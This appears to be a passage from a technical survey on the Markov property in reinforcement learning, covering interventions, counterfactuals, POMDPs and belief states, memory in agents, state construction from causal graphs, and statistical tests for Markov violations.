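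If the mayor orders the service to run today, the probability that it runs tomorrow is 1.0 if the depot uses the new bus, 0.6 if it uses the old bus, and 0.8 if it tosses the coin again to choose. So do(running) has no single probability until the order specifies how to choose the bus. The kernel gives the right answer only if the intervention produces the same mixture of buses as the depot's usual routine.

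### Agents that never set their own states

One might object that a reinforcement learning agent never chooses a state, so it may make no sense to ask what would happen if it did.

But if the environment is a simulator, a programmer can also intervene. Loading a state s into the simulator's memory, choosing an action a and running it for one step carries out do(S_t = s) and do(A_t = a). If s covers every variable that the program uses, apart from fresh random numbers, the next state depends only on s, a and those random numbers, so the kernel gives the right probabilities. If s covers only what appears on the screen, setting it changes the display without changing the variables that produce the next one.

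Luczkow lists several levels at which a programmer could interfere, from a single register in the computer's memory to an attribute of an object in the program. Some edits produce states that the game's rules forbid, such as a chessboard with three kings, so he considers limiting the edits to valid states. He also points out that reinforcement learning environments usually provide no way to make such edits, and that allowing them would make comparisons with human learners unfair. These are good reasons not to let a learning agent edit its world, but they don't affect whether one state of the simulator causes the next.

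Outside a simulator, people can push a robot to another spot or warm a room with a blower, but these physical interventions are less precise than loading a saved game. An hour of central heating warms the walls as well as the air. A blower may warm only the air, in which case the room cools faster. If rooms just warmed by a blower stayed warm less than 80% of the time, we would learn that "warm" covers at least two situations with different futures.

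Nayebi assumes that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so the agent could do part of the test itself by reaching the same state by several routes and checking whether what happens next depends on the route. This could expose a problem with the kernel, but only on routes the agent's actions can produce. For example, the agent could not separate the gauge reading from the level in the tank by using the drain.

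Luczkow takes the objection further and argues that even the agent's actions are not interventions. An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, whereas a policy makes the action depend on the state. He is right about the definition, but it makes little difference for prediction. If the state is the action's only direct cause and we know the state, Schulte and Poupart's result gives the same probabilities whether the policy chose the action or an outsider imposed it. The difference matters when something unrecorded influences both the action and the next state.

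### What the kernel leaves open

Even if the kernel gives the right probabilities for every intervention on states and actions, it may not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

Two imaginary fairground machines each have a red button and a blue button. Each machine flips a hidden fair coin before the player presses a button. On the first machine, the player wins on heads, whichever button they press. On the second, red wins on heads and blue wins on tails. Let U be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, A be 0 for red and 1 for blue, and S' be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first machine follows S' = U. The second follows S' = U xor A, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1.

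Either button wins half the time on both machines, so they have the same kernel and no amount of play would distinguish them. But if a player presses red and loses, the coin must have shown tails. Blue would then have lost too on the first machine, but won on the second.

Calculations of this kind involve working out the noise from what happened, changing the action, and then recomputing the outcome with the same noise. Schulte and Poupart distinguish these hindsight questions from plain what-if questions, which do not use the outcome. For example, before the player learns the result, the answer to "what if I had pressed blue instead?" is 0.5 on both machines. Schulte and Poupart show that an agent learning from its own experience can use ordinary conditional probabilities to answer what-if questions but not hindsight questions. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of P(s' | s, do(a))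 does not generally settle questions about the outcomes of two different actions on the same occasion.

How much can we say without knowing which machine it is? Lally and colleagues use a method that treats each value of the noise as a complete list of what would happen for every state and action. For the fairground machines there are four such lists: both buttons win, both lose, only red wins, or only blue wins. Let x be the probability that both win. Since each button wins half the time, "both lose" must also have probability x, and the other two lists must each have probability 0.5 − x. Then

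P(blue would have won | red lost) = (0.5 − x) / 0.5 = 1 − 2x

The kernel allows any x from 0 to 0.5, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 1. The first machine has x = 0.5 and the second has x = 0.

Lally and colleagues note that the limits a kernel puts on such probabilities tend to be loose or completely uninformative, and that they get worse over a long sequence of steps. To narrow these limits, their paper adds two assumptions. Under counterfactual stability, a different action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Under counterfactual monotonicity, seeing an outcome never lowers that outcome's probability in the imagined alternative, and never raises the probability of a possible outcome that did not occur.

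In the fairground example, stability implies that a player who lost with red would also have lost with blue, because both have the same chance of winning. This is correct for the first machine but wrong for the second, which is also possible. The assumptions are meant to avoid unintuitive answers, and they may often be sensible in medicine. But using them adds a belief about the mechanism to the information in the kernel.

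People can also disagree about what chance is. In *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) object to the idea that all randomness comes from hidden variables with definite values, since some of it may be irreducible. On their account, an MDP together with a policy is already a complete causal model if it leaves out no hidden variable. From a losing press of red, we learn only that this press lost. Blue would have won with probability 0.5, the value given by the kernel. That answer seems natural for a machine that tosses its coin only after the press, but it is wrong for both machines above, where the coin has already landed.

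Most real cases are mixed, so their method allows for a hidden variable but limits how much it can change the odds of each transition. They tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment that hides whether the patient has diabetes, as 20% do. Starting from records of mediocre treatment, they looked for policies that would have done better even under the most pessimistic assumptions about the hidden variable. For diabetic patients, the new policies improved the total reward by an average of 7.4, against a predicted 3.4, on a scale where death scores −10 and discharge scores +10. For patients without diabetes, the average improvement was 5.0, against a predicted loss of 0.5. These averages come from only ten patient records in each group, and the results varied widely, but they suggest that it is sometimes possible to find a better policy without knowing exactly what it would have achieved.

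*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes the gap as one between general and singular causes, and shows that models with the same general causes can have very different singular causes. On the second fairground machine, the choice of button doesn't affect the probability of winning, but pressing red did cause this particular loss.

The same can be true of states. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every minute and flips a lamp's switch if the coin lands heads. Whether the lamp is on or off now, it will be on in a minute with probability 0.5, even if its current state was set by hand. By the direct-effect test, the lamp's current state does not cause the next one, and the record looks just like that of a lamp that the coin turns on for heads and off for tails. Yet if the lamp is on now and the coin lands tails, the lamp will be on in a minute because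 it is on now. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time instead, turning the lamp on gives a 0.4 probability that it is on a minute later, and turning it off gives 0.6. The test then detects the effect, which averages out to zero with a fair coin.

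## Hidden variables that make observations depend on the past

The gauge on the water tank always showed the true level, so its readings had the Markov property even though the level itself was missing from the record. Suppose instead that each reading is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the first two readings are high, the third will be high with probability 0.70. If the first is low and the second is high, the probability is only 0.54. The water level still has the Markov property, but the readings no longer do, because two high readings are stronger evidence of a full tank than a low reading followed by a high one.

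The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) credits to Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define it as an MDP plus a set of possible observations and a function O(o | s', a), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s'. The agent receives only the observations, which need not be Markov even though the states are.

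### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a box holds two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly for a whole episode, meaning one run of the process from start to finish. The coin's bias is the hidden state, the results of the tosses are the observations, and there are no actions.

After one head, the probability that this is the 0.9 coin is

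0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

so the next toss is heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same calculation works for longer records.

| Tosses so far | Probability of the 0.9 coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| heads, heads | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| tails, heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two records both end in heads, but they give different probabilities for the next toss. The tosses are therefore not Markov.

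Yet no toss causes another. If someone places the coin heads up instead of tossing it, the probability that the next toss is heads stays at 0.5, because the placement gives no information about the coin's bias. Seeing a toss land heads raises that probability to 0.82. In the nurse's rota, the night before last did affect tomorrow. The coin's record also depends on the toss before last, even though that toss has no effect on later ones, so dependence on the past is not evidence that the past acts directly.

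A longer memory made the rota Markov, but no finite window of past tosses makes the tosses Markov. Suppose the last ten tosses were all heads. If those were the only tosses so far, the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.9, to many decimal places. If ten tails came before them, the probability is 0.5. The same problem arises for a window of any length k, since k heads might or might not follow k tails.

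A single number does what no window can. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin are

(0.9ʰ × 0.1ᵗ) / (0.1ʰ × 0.9ᵗ) = 9ʰ⁻ᵗ

The forecast for the next toss depends only on d = h − t, the number of heads minus the number of tails so far. The next toss is heads with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 9ᵈ / (1 + 9ᵈ). Heads raises d by one and tails lowers it by one, so the probabilities for the next value of d depend only on the current value, and d is a Markov state. But d doesn't cause the tosses, because adding a head to the tally by mistake would change the forecast without changing the coin.

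### Why the links reach so far back

The causal graph of the coin has an arrow from the bias to every toss and no arrows between tosses. Xu and colleagues point out that, under the causal Markov condition, two variables are conditionally independent given the known variables if the known variables block every path between them. A path may follow arrows in either direction. A known variable on the path blocks it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. A variable where arrows meet this way blocks the path only while it and all its effects are unknown.

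The path toss 1 ← bias → toss 3 connects the first toss to the third. Knowing the second toss doesn't block this path, because the second toss isn't on it. Knowing the bias would block it, and each toss would be heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the bias, regardless of the earlier tosses.

A POMDP has the same kind of path:

O_{t−1} ← S_{t−1} → S_t → S_{t+1} → O_{t+1}

The current observation O_t is an effect of S_t but is not on the path, so the path stays open unless the agent knows S_t. Similar paths run from much earlier observations and from earlier actions, so turning a key can matter many steps later even though the door has looked the same throughout.

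An open path allows two observations to be dependent but doesn't determine how strongly. The tank's level stays the same each hour with probability 0.9, and the correlation between its levels is multiplied by 0.8 for each hour that separates them. After a day the correlation is below 0.005, so yesterday's readings are nearly useless for estimating the current level. The coin's bias never changes, so the first toss is as informative about it as the latest.

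A modeller who leaves out the bias can still fit the observed tosses by drawing an arrow from every toss to every later one, but that graph is causally wrong, like the clinic's reversed graph. Adding a hidden variable is often better, though a finite number of hidden states can't reproduce every kind of dependence. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, construct environments that no finite POMDP matches.

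### Belief states

The coin's tally is a special case of a general method. The belief state b gives the probability b(s) of each hidden state s, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b'(s') = O(o | s', a) × Σₛ P(s' | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each next state before the agent uses the new observation. Multiplying by O(o | s', a) gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The coin's state never changes, so the sum leaves the belief unchanged and only the observation can change it.

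Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. When the robot tries to move east or west, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the opposite way. If a wall blocks it, it stays put. At first the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three squares that look alike. After it tries to move east, but before it looks, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It doesn't see the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

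The robot saw the same thing after both failed moves east, but a move west would reach the goal with probability 0.45 after the first failure and 0.68 after the second.

The belief state is Markov because the history influences what comes next only through b. Given the belief, the action and the next observation, the formula fixes the next belief. The only uncertain part is the observation, and its probability is

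P(o | history, a) = Σₛ' O(o | s', a) Σₛ P(s' | s, a) b(s)

The hidden states are Markov, so once we know s and a, the history makes no difference to s' or o. The belief b(s) already contains all the information the history gives about s. The same reasoning applies to the reward, whose expected value is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). An agent that sees its rewards should count them as observations, since they are also evidence about the state. The beliefs therefore form an MDP, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original POMDP. All this assumes that the agent chooses its actions from the recorded history; if a hidden variable also influenced them, the actions would be evidence about that variable.

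Remembering only the most likely state would not be enough. The 0.9 coin is the most likely one after either one head or two, but the probability of another head is 0.82 after one and 0.89 after two. A robot that keeps track of how uncertain it is about its location can also decide to stop and read a sign.

The agent needs a correct model to calculate these probabilities. If one coin in a hundred lands heads with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, then after a single head the chance that the coin is the 0.9 kind is 0.083. An agent that assumed equal numbers of each kind would calculate 0.9. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of hidden variables. Thirty hidden on-off switches have about a billion joint settings, each with its own probability. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller call exact belief states intractable in large problems, but report that an approximate belief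 state can often stay fairly close to the exact one.

### Treating observations as states

A learner could skip all this and treat each observation as a state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied such learners in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Their simplest example has two hidden states and one observation, and it amounts to a game with two buttons. A player earns 1 for pressing a different button from last time and loses 1 for pressing the same one. The hidden state is the last button pressed, and the display never changes. With a discount rate of 0.9, the returns are as follows.

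| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| press the other button, knowing the last one pressed | 10 |
| alternate, without knowing the starting state | 8 at worst |
| toss a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| always press the same button | −8 at best |

Without memory, a deterministic policy has to press the same button forever. Choosing at random does much better, which is why Singh and colleagues recommend including random policies in the search. A policy that remembers its last button press does far better still, and increasing the rewards and penalties can make its advantage over random choice as large as one likes.

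Q-learning can do worse than fail to find a good policy here. The algorithm estimates the return from taking each action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Singh and colleagues prove that, if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, the estimates settle at the solution of

Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) × ( R(s, a) + γ Σₒ' P(o' | s, a) maxₐ' Q(o', a') )

Here P(s | o, a) is how often the hidden state is s when the agent sees o and takes a during learning. This is a Bellman equation averaged over hidden states, and how the agent explores determines the weights.

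Suppose the agent explores the two-button game by pressing A nine times in ten. The last button was then usually A, so pressing B earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and pressing A loses 0.8. The equation gives Q(B) = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 and Q(A) = −0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.4. The agent therefore learns to always press B, with an estimated return of 8. The actual return from always pressing B is −8 at best, because B was valuable only while the agent was mostly pressing A. If the agent had mostly pressed B while exploring, it would have learned to always press A. In a true MDP, how the agent explores doesn't affect the final estimates, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

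It may not even be clear which memoryless policy is best. Suppose travellers from the north must turn left at a junction and travellers from the south must turn right, but the junction looks the same to both. Any rule that helps one group harms the other. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest ranking policies by their average reward per step. Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding an optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. According to the same paper, memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems, so the two-button game is an extreme case.

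Even when a good memoryless policy exists, learning may not find it. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analyses an agent that tries to hold a quantity v near zero while a hidden force pushes it around. The best controller with memory has an average cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless policy, which pushes back with a force of 1.649 times v, has a cost of 0.2196, only 10.4% more. But a standard learner's average update points away from this policy and becomes zero only when the multiplier is 24.79, where the cost is a further 35% higher.

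The reason is that the hidden force replaces the deviations that the agent removes, so v seems to return to zero very slowly. The learner's value estimates depend only on v, so they include this persistence as if it came from v itself. At the best memoryless policy, the estimated coefficient of v² is therefore 16.7 instead of 1.11. Large deviations then seem far worse than they are, and the agent pushes back too hard. Gözel does not claim that learners reach the final resting point. Six simulated learners that started at the best policy all moved away from it, but had reached a strength of only about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

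If the learner adds up observed costs over many steps before relying on its own estimate of the rest, the resting point moves almost back to the best memoryless policy, at a cost of 0.2198. Singh and colleagues had already noted that averaging predictions over several steps can reveal differences that one-step methods miss. In the rolling-ball example, a learner that waits for the final reward assigns the correct values to both starting positions.

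Memory made little difference in Gözel's experiments with neural networks. Giving the networks the last 32 observations changed the typical cost from 0.3175 to 0.3165 with a short lookahead, and from 0.2338 to 0.2265 with a long one. The extra observations did help in an earlier implementation of Gözel's, so this result may depend on details of the software. Still, it shows that a network given the relevant history won't necessarily learn to use it.

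### Memory in trained agents

Other experiments show clearer benefits from memory. In a simulation of chemotherapy, *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found little difference between agents with and without memory when they could see the patient's full state, but a large difference when their information was noisy and incomplete. One agent with memory scored 389 with full information and 380 without it. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), a robot's memory of its past actions helped more when its observations hid more. Extra demonstrations improved the robot with memory, but not the one that saw only the current image. The reason is the same as in the coin example, where a million more records would pin down the figure of 0.82 very precisely but wouldn't help a player who remembers only the last toss to tell which coin is in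 play.

Mysore trained three standard algorithms with sensor errors that partly carry over from one step to the next, and found significantly lower rewards in 13 of 16 combinations of algorithm and task. This is limited evidence about the Markov property, because in Mysore's formula errors that carry over more also grow larger. When each error keeps nine tenths of the previous one, the long-run variance is 5.3 times that of independent errors, and larger errors would lower rewards even if they were independent.

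Most agents with memory don't calculate a belief state, because they have no model of the hidden states. A recurrent network instead keeps a list of numbers h and updates it with each observation, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t). This has the same form as the belief update, but a useful f has to be learned. (In the two-button game, the network would also need the agent's actions as input, because the observations never change.) A simpler option is a memory trace, a running average that gives older observations less and less weight. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) proves that in some environments an agent needs much less data to learn from traces than from a window. A trace would be better suited to a coin whose bias drifts than to one whose bias is fixed, since with a fixed bias old tosses should keep their full weight.

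The update rule may not need training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. In one test, the agent sees a single bit and must report it after a delay. One type of untrained memory always succeeded with delays of up to 256 steps, while the trained version managed 512. Across 18 settings of a memory benchmark, the same untrained type scored 0.464, and the trained version scored 0.458. Another type reached only 89% of its trained version's score. A random network can work because different histories usually produce different internal values, and the trained layers can learn which differences matter.

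Wang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which agents with untrained recurrent networks failed at tasks that involve counting. The coin task also involves counting. An agent could carry one bit perfectly across 256 steps and still be unable to keep a running tally of heads minus tails.

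## Building a Markov state from observations and testing it

A recurrent network has to learn what to remember. A simpler approach is to give the agent its last few observations and discard everything older. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained neural networks on seven Atari video games and used the last four screen images as a single input. This is the stack of k values described earlier, with k = 4, and is called frame stacking when the observations are images.

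A single image shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. In *Pixel to policy* (2023), an agent was trained on Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The agent was poor at sensing the ball's direction from single images and improved when given a stack of images.

*Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) describes a setup in which the agent keeps every fourth image and stacks the latest four. The oldest is therefore 12 images behind the newest, which is a fifth of a second at 60 images a second. Using the stack as a state assumes that earlier events affect the future only through what these four images show. This is plausible for a ball in flight, but it would be false in a game where picking up a key unlocks a distant door and nothing on the screen shows that this has happened.

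Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, could not find an Atari game that remained partially observable given four images, so they made one by making Pong's screen flicker. Working out the ball's velocity requires seeing it at least twice. If each image goes blank with probability one half, a stack of four images shows the ball fewer than two times in 31% of cases, and a stack of ten in only 1%. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning* (2019) points out that a network with a fixed stack can't use anything older than the images in that stack.

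But a longer window isn't always better. Each extra image adds 84 × 84 = 7,056 numbers to the input, most of them irrelevant to the next move. Hausknecht and Stone also trained a recurrent network that received one image at a time from the same ten-image history. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the recurrent network beat both the four-image and the ten-image stack on flickering Pong, but had no significant advantage on other Atari games.

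In one study of medical records, policies had lower estimated values when they used too little history or too much. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, used eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hour's record contained the person's average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten, exercise and insulin. They learned insulin policies from three people's records and estimated the value of those policies on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the group. The estimated value, where higher is better, was −90.8 with one hour of history, −52.6 with four and −65.1 with nine. The pattern is noisy, since eight hours scored −54.9, and nobody tried the policies on patients.

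### Reading a state off a causal graph

A window keeps every variable for the same length of time, even variables that don't matter. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL*, show how to use a causal graph to choose which variables to keep. Their graph has a separate node for every variable at every time step, and its arrows can skip steps. They assume that the graph is already known and includes all confounders, and that the causal Markov condition holds.

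They call a selection of past and present observations a valid state if it has the Markov property for every sequence of actions and if the best action given the selection is also the best action given the whole window.

For example, suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir. Each day it observes the water level L, the rain F in the hills and the wind V. Rain takes two days to reach the reservoir, so

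L_{t+1} = L_t + F_{t−1} − A_t

where A_t is the amount of water the agent releases. The rain on each day is independent of everything earlier, the wind affects only later wind, and the reward depends on the level and the action.

Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives four conditions for a valid state. First, the state must contain the reward's direct causes other than the action, which here means L_t. Second, it must contain everything observed so far that directly causes a new variable in the next state. Tomorrow's level has two such causes, today's level and yesterday's rain. If the state left out yesterday's rain, two reservoirs with the same level and weather today could share a state but have levels three metres apart tomorrow.

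The second condition also covers indirect causes that act within one time step. Suppose today's temperature affects tomorrow's temperature, which affects tomorrow's level through evaporation. Today's temperature then has to be in the state, even though it has no arrow to tomorrow's level. Xu and colleagues call tomorrow's variables, together with their same-day causes, the extended next state.

The other two conditions prevent old observations from linking earlier states to later ones in ways that bypass the states in between. If the next state includes an old observation that the current state doesn't, the current state must keep the variables from earlier states that are connected to that observation in specified ways. If a variable is in the state at two times, it must also be in the state at every time in between. If Monday's and Wednesday's states both included Sunday's rain but Tuesday's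 didn't, Monday's state would contain information about Wednesday's that Tuesday's lacked.

Algorithm G.1 finds a state that meets all four conditions by working backwards from the last day, T. Each day's state combines three sets of variables, shown here for the reservoir.

| Day | In the next day's state and already observed | Observed causes of the next day's new variables | Causes of the reward | State |
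|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | none | none | L_T | L_T |
| T−1 | none | L_{T−1}, F_{T−2} | L_{T−1} | L_{T−1}, F_{T−2} |
| T−2 | F_{T−2} | L_{T−2}, F_{T−3} | L_{T−2} | L_{T−2}, F_{T−2}, F_{T−3} |
| T−3 | F_{T−3} | L_{T−3}, F_{T−4} | L_{T−3} | L_{T−3}, F_{T−3}, F_{T−4} |

From then on, each day's state consists of that day's level, that day's rain and the previous day's rain. These are three of the six variables in a two-day window, and wind is never included. Near the end the state needs fewer variables, because rain that falls on day T−1 can't reach the reservoir in time to matter.

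Tomorrow's state contains tomorrow's level, today's rain and tomorrow's rain. Today's state and action determine the level, today's rain is already known, and tomorrow's rain is independent of the past. Earlier observations and actions therefore don't improve the prediction of tomorrow's state, so the state is Markov.

If the state left out today's rain, it would still be Markov, provided the agent's actions didn't depend on that rain, but the agent would make worse decisions. Suppose the level is 9 m, no rain fell yesterday, the reservoir overflows above 10 m and the gates can release at most 1 m a day. If today's rain will add 3 m, the agent has to release water both today and tomorrow to keep the level at 10 m. An agent that learns about the rain a day late can only get the level down to 11 m. So a valid state has to keep the information needed to choose the best action, as well as being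 Markov.

Xu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's state is minimal, meaning that if any variable is removed, the smaller state is invalid for some process with the same causal graph. For simplicity, they assume that an action affects only the next step's observations. If released water took two days to leave the reservoir, the state would have to include yesterday's action.

### Noise that several time steps share

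The method can fail if the same noise affects several time steps. Xu and colleagues give the example of a chain X_0 → X_1 → X_2 → X_3 in which one noise variable influences all four nodes. The rolling ball from earlier fits this description. Its position follows

X_{t+1} = X_t + U

where U is +1 or −1 for the whole run. If the graph contains only positions, it is a simple chain, and when the reward depends on the position, the algorithm returns the current position as the state. But position alone isn't Markov, because it leaves out which way the ball is rolling.

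The causal Markov condition fails here because an earlier position reveals U, and U affects the next position. U is in effect a hidden variable with an arrow to every position, but the graph omits those arrows. A state made of two successive positions would be enough for the ball, though we couldn't learn that from the graph. If the shared noise were something like a coin's unknown bias, no fixed number of past observations would be enough.

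### Minimal states in deep networks

A minimal state contains enough information to make the best decisions, but a neural network still has to learn how to use it. Xu and colleagues tested this on randomly generated processes with linear equations and ten variables per time step. Direct causes went back up to 5 or 10 steps, and episodes lasted 25 or 30 steps, which gave four settings. All the agents used a variant of Q-learning with a neural network.

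One agent received the full window, with up to 60 or 110 values, and another received only the minimal state. The agent with the minimal state did worse in three of the four settings, even though the researchers had given the algorithm the true causal graph.

A third agent used Multi-Order State Exposure (MOSE), a method the paper introduces, which starts with every value in the window and learns which ones to hide from the part of the network that estimates future reward. A fourth used Causal MOSE, which does the same but never hides the variables in the minimal state. Over 500,000 episodes, averaged over 18 randomly generated instances, the MOSE agent outperformed both the window agent and the minimal-state agent, and the Causal MOSE agent outperformed the MOSE agent.

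Xu and colleagues suggest that redundant variables help a network estimate future reward from limited data. In their experiments, the network with the minimal state fitted its early experience too closely and then predicted later experience badly. This explanation is plausible, but MOSE also has an attention layer that scores the variables, so some of its lead may come from the architecture. Comparing the window with the minimal state gives cleaner evidence that redundancy helps, because mainly the input differs.

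The advantage was less clear in harder tests. With nonlinear equations and 20 variables per step, the agents' rewards were similar, although MOSE's eventually exceeded those of the window and the minimal state. On two Atari games, Xu and colleagues compared MOSE with R2D2, an established agent with a recurrent network, after two million steps of training.

| Game | R2D2 | MOSE |
|---|---|---|
| BattleZone | 12,435 ± 1,009 | 15,640 ± 5,410 |
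| Krull | 5,557 ± 889 | 7,483 ± 78 |

The improvement on Krull looks reliable, but the improvement on BattleZone is smaller than the margin of error. Nobody knows the causal graphs of these games, so this experiment could not include the minimal state.

### Testing the record in both directions

Without a causal graph, one can propose a state and test whether it has the Markov property. If it does, any part of the next state that can't be predicted from the current state and action should be unrelated to the past.

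Shi and colleagues test the Markov property with two learners. A forward learner predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward learner predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. The test multiplies the forward error by the backward error at each step and averages the products. If the Markov property holds, the average should be close to zero.

In the rolling-ball example, the state is the ball's position. When the ball is at 5 m, it is equally likely to have come from either side, so both learners' best guess is 5 m. If the ball came from 4 m, the backward error is −1 and the forward error is +1, since the ball goes on to 6 m. If it came from 6 m, the signs are reversed. The product of the two errors is −1 in both cases, so its average is −1 and the test detects the violation.

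Averages of raw errors can miss some violations. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a price rises or falls each day, but the size of the change is usually the same as two days earlier. The changes on different days are then uncorrelated, although the older change tells us how large the next one is likely to be. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the learners to sines and cosines of the data. A cosine treats a rise and a fall of the same size alike, so it can reveal this link. Writing X_t for the state and action at time t, and combining the sines and cosines into complex exponentials, the test checks whether

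E[ (e^{iμ·S_{t+q+1}} − φ(μ | X_{t+q})) × (e^{iν·X_{t−1}} − ψ(ν | X_t)) ] = 0

Here φ and ψ are the forward and backward predictions, μ and ν are random frequencies, and q sets the distance between the two steps. If the state is Markov, the average is zero as long as either learner is correct, so errors in one learner affect the test less. For the backward learner, this requires that the agent chose its actions from the current state alone. The experiments used 100 random frequency pairs, with distances from 0 to 8. The test rejects the Markov property if the largest average, after scaling for the amount of data, is larger than expected by chance.

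To choose a window, Shi and colleagues test one step of history, then two, and so on, until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. In the diabetes data, the p-values for windows of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the property holds. With a threshold of 0.01, the procedure stops at four hours, which was also the window with the highest estimated policy value. With a threshold of 0.1, it would have continued to five. In simulated patients whose glucose depended on the last four hours, the test rejected windows that were long enough at about the rate set by the threshold, and it rejected windows that were too short more often as the number of patients increased.

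Hidden variables make it harder to build a Markov state. In the Tiger problem, a tiger sits behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it behind the correct door with probability 0.7. The tiger never moves, so no fixed window of sounds is Markov. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov assumption well over half the time in almost all cases, but less often for longer windows. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's location to the state, which makes it Markov, false rejections stayed near the expected rate.

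The step-by-step procedure concludes that there is a hidden state only if the test rejects every window, so it can reach the wrong conclusion even when each test usually rejects. If each of ten tests independently rejected 80% of the time, all ten would reject only 11% of the time. The real tests share data, so they aren't independent, but the procedure can still stop too early and accept a window that is not Markov.

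### Scores for how badly the property fails

The test of Shi and colleagues answers yes or no. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score for the size of the violation. It uses PCMCI, a method that searches time series for possible causal links. For every pair of variables, PCMCI measures the correlation that remains between them at various delays after accounting for other variables. The score counts links of two steps or more with a p-value p of at most 0.05. A link with delay k and remaining correlation c adds

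(k − 1) × |c| × (−ln p)

to a total, which Mysore then divides by N² Σ(k − 1), where N is the number of variables and the sum runs over the delays from two steps up. With four variables and delays up to five steps, a link with k = 3, c = 0.28 and p = 0.00001 contributes 0.04. If a longer record lowered p to 0.0000000001 without changing the correlation, the contribution would double. The score therefore mixes the strength of the dependence with the amount of data.

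Mysore tested the score on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot). The score was near zero with clean observations. It increased when sensor errors carried over from one step to the next, and rewards usually fell as it rose. In CartPole, rewards were 200 to 250 when the score was 0.2 to 0.3, and below 100 when it was 0.7 to 0.9. Hiding the pole's angle or angular velocity also raised the score and lowered the reward, but hiding the cart's position made little difference.

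The score often stayed near zero when the sensor errors were independent, even as rewards collapsed. Mysore took this as a sign that independent noise often leaves the Markov property intact. But independent errors in the water gauge made its readings depend on the past, so a low score may only mean that the method missed the violation. PCMCI as Mysore used it detects only linear dependence, so it would also miss the price changes. And some of the worst agents failed so quickly that their records were too short to reveal long delays.

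As with the coin tosses, the links that do appear need not be causes.

In 2026, Mysore replaced PCMCI with a test of prediction. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict what the forest got wrong, one from the current step alone and the other from the current step and the two before it. The score is the fraction by which the extra history reduces the squared error:

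score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

Negative values count as zero. If history reduces the error from 1.00 to 0.58, for example, the score is 0.42.

Mysore tested this score on the same 16 combinations of task and algorithm as the reward experiments described earlier, varying how strongly the sensor errors persisted. The score rose with persistence in seven combinations, most clearly for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 observed variables. It fell in eight. Mysore attributes this to the forest learning the pattern of the noise in tasks with few variables, which leaves nothing for the second stage to detect.

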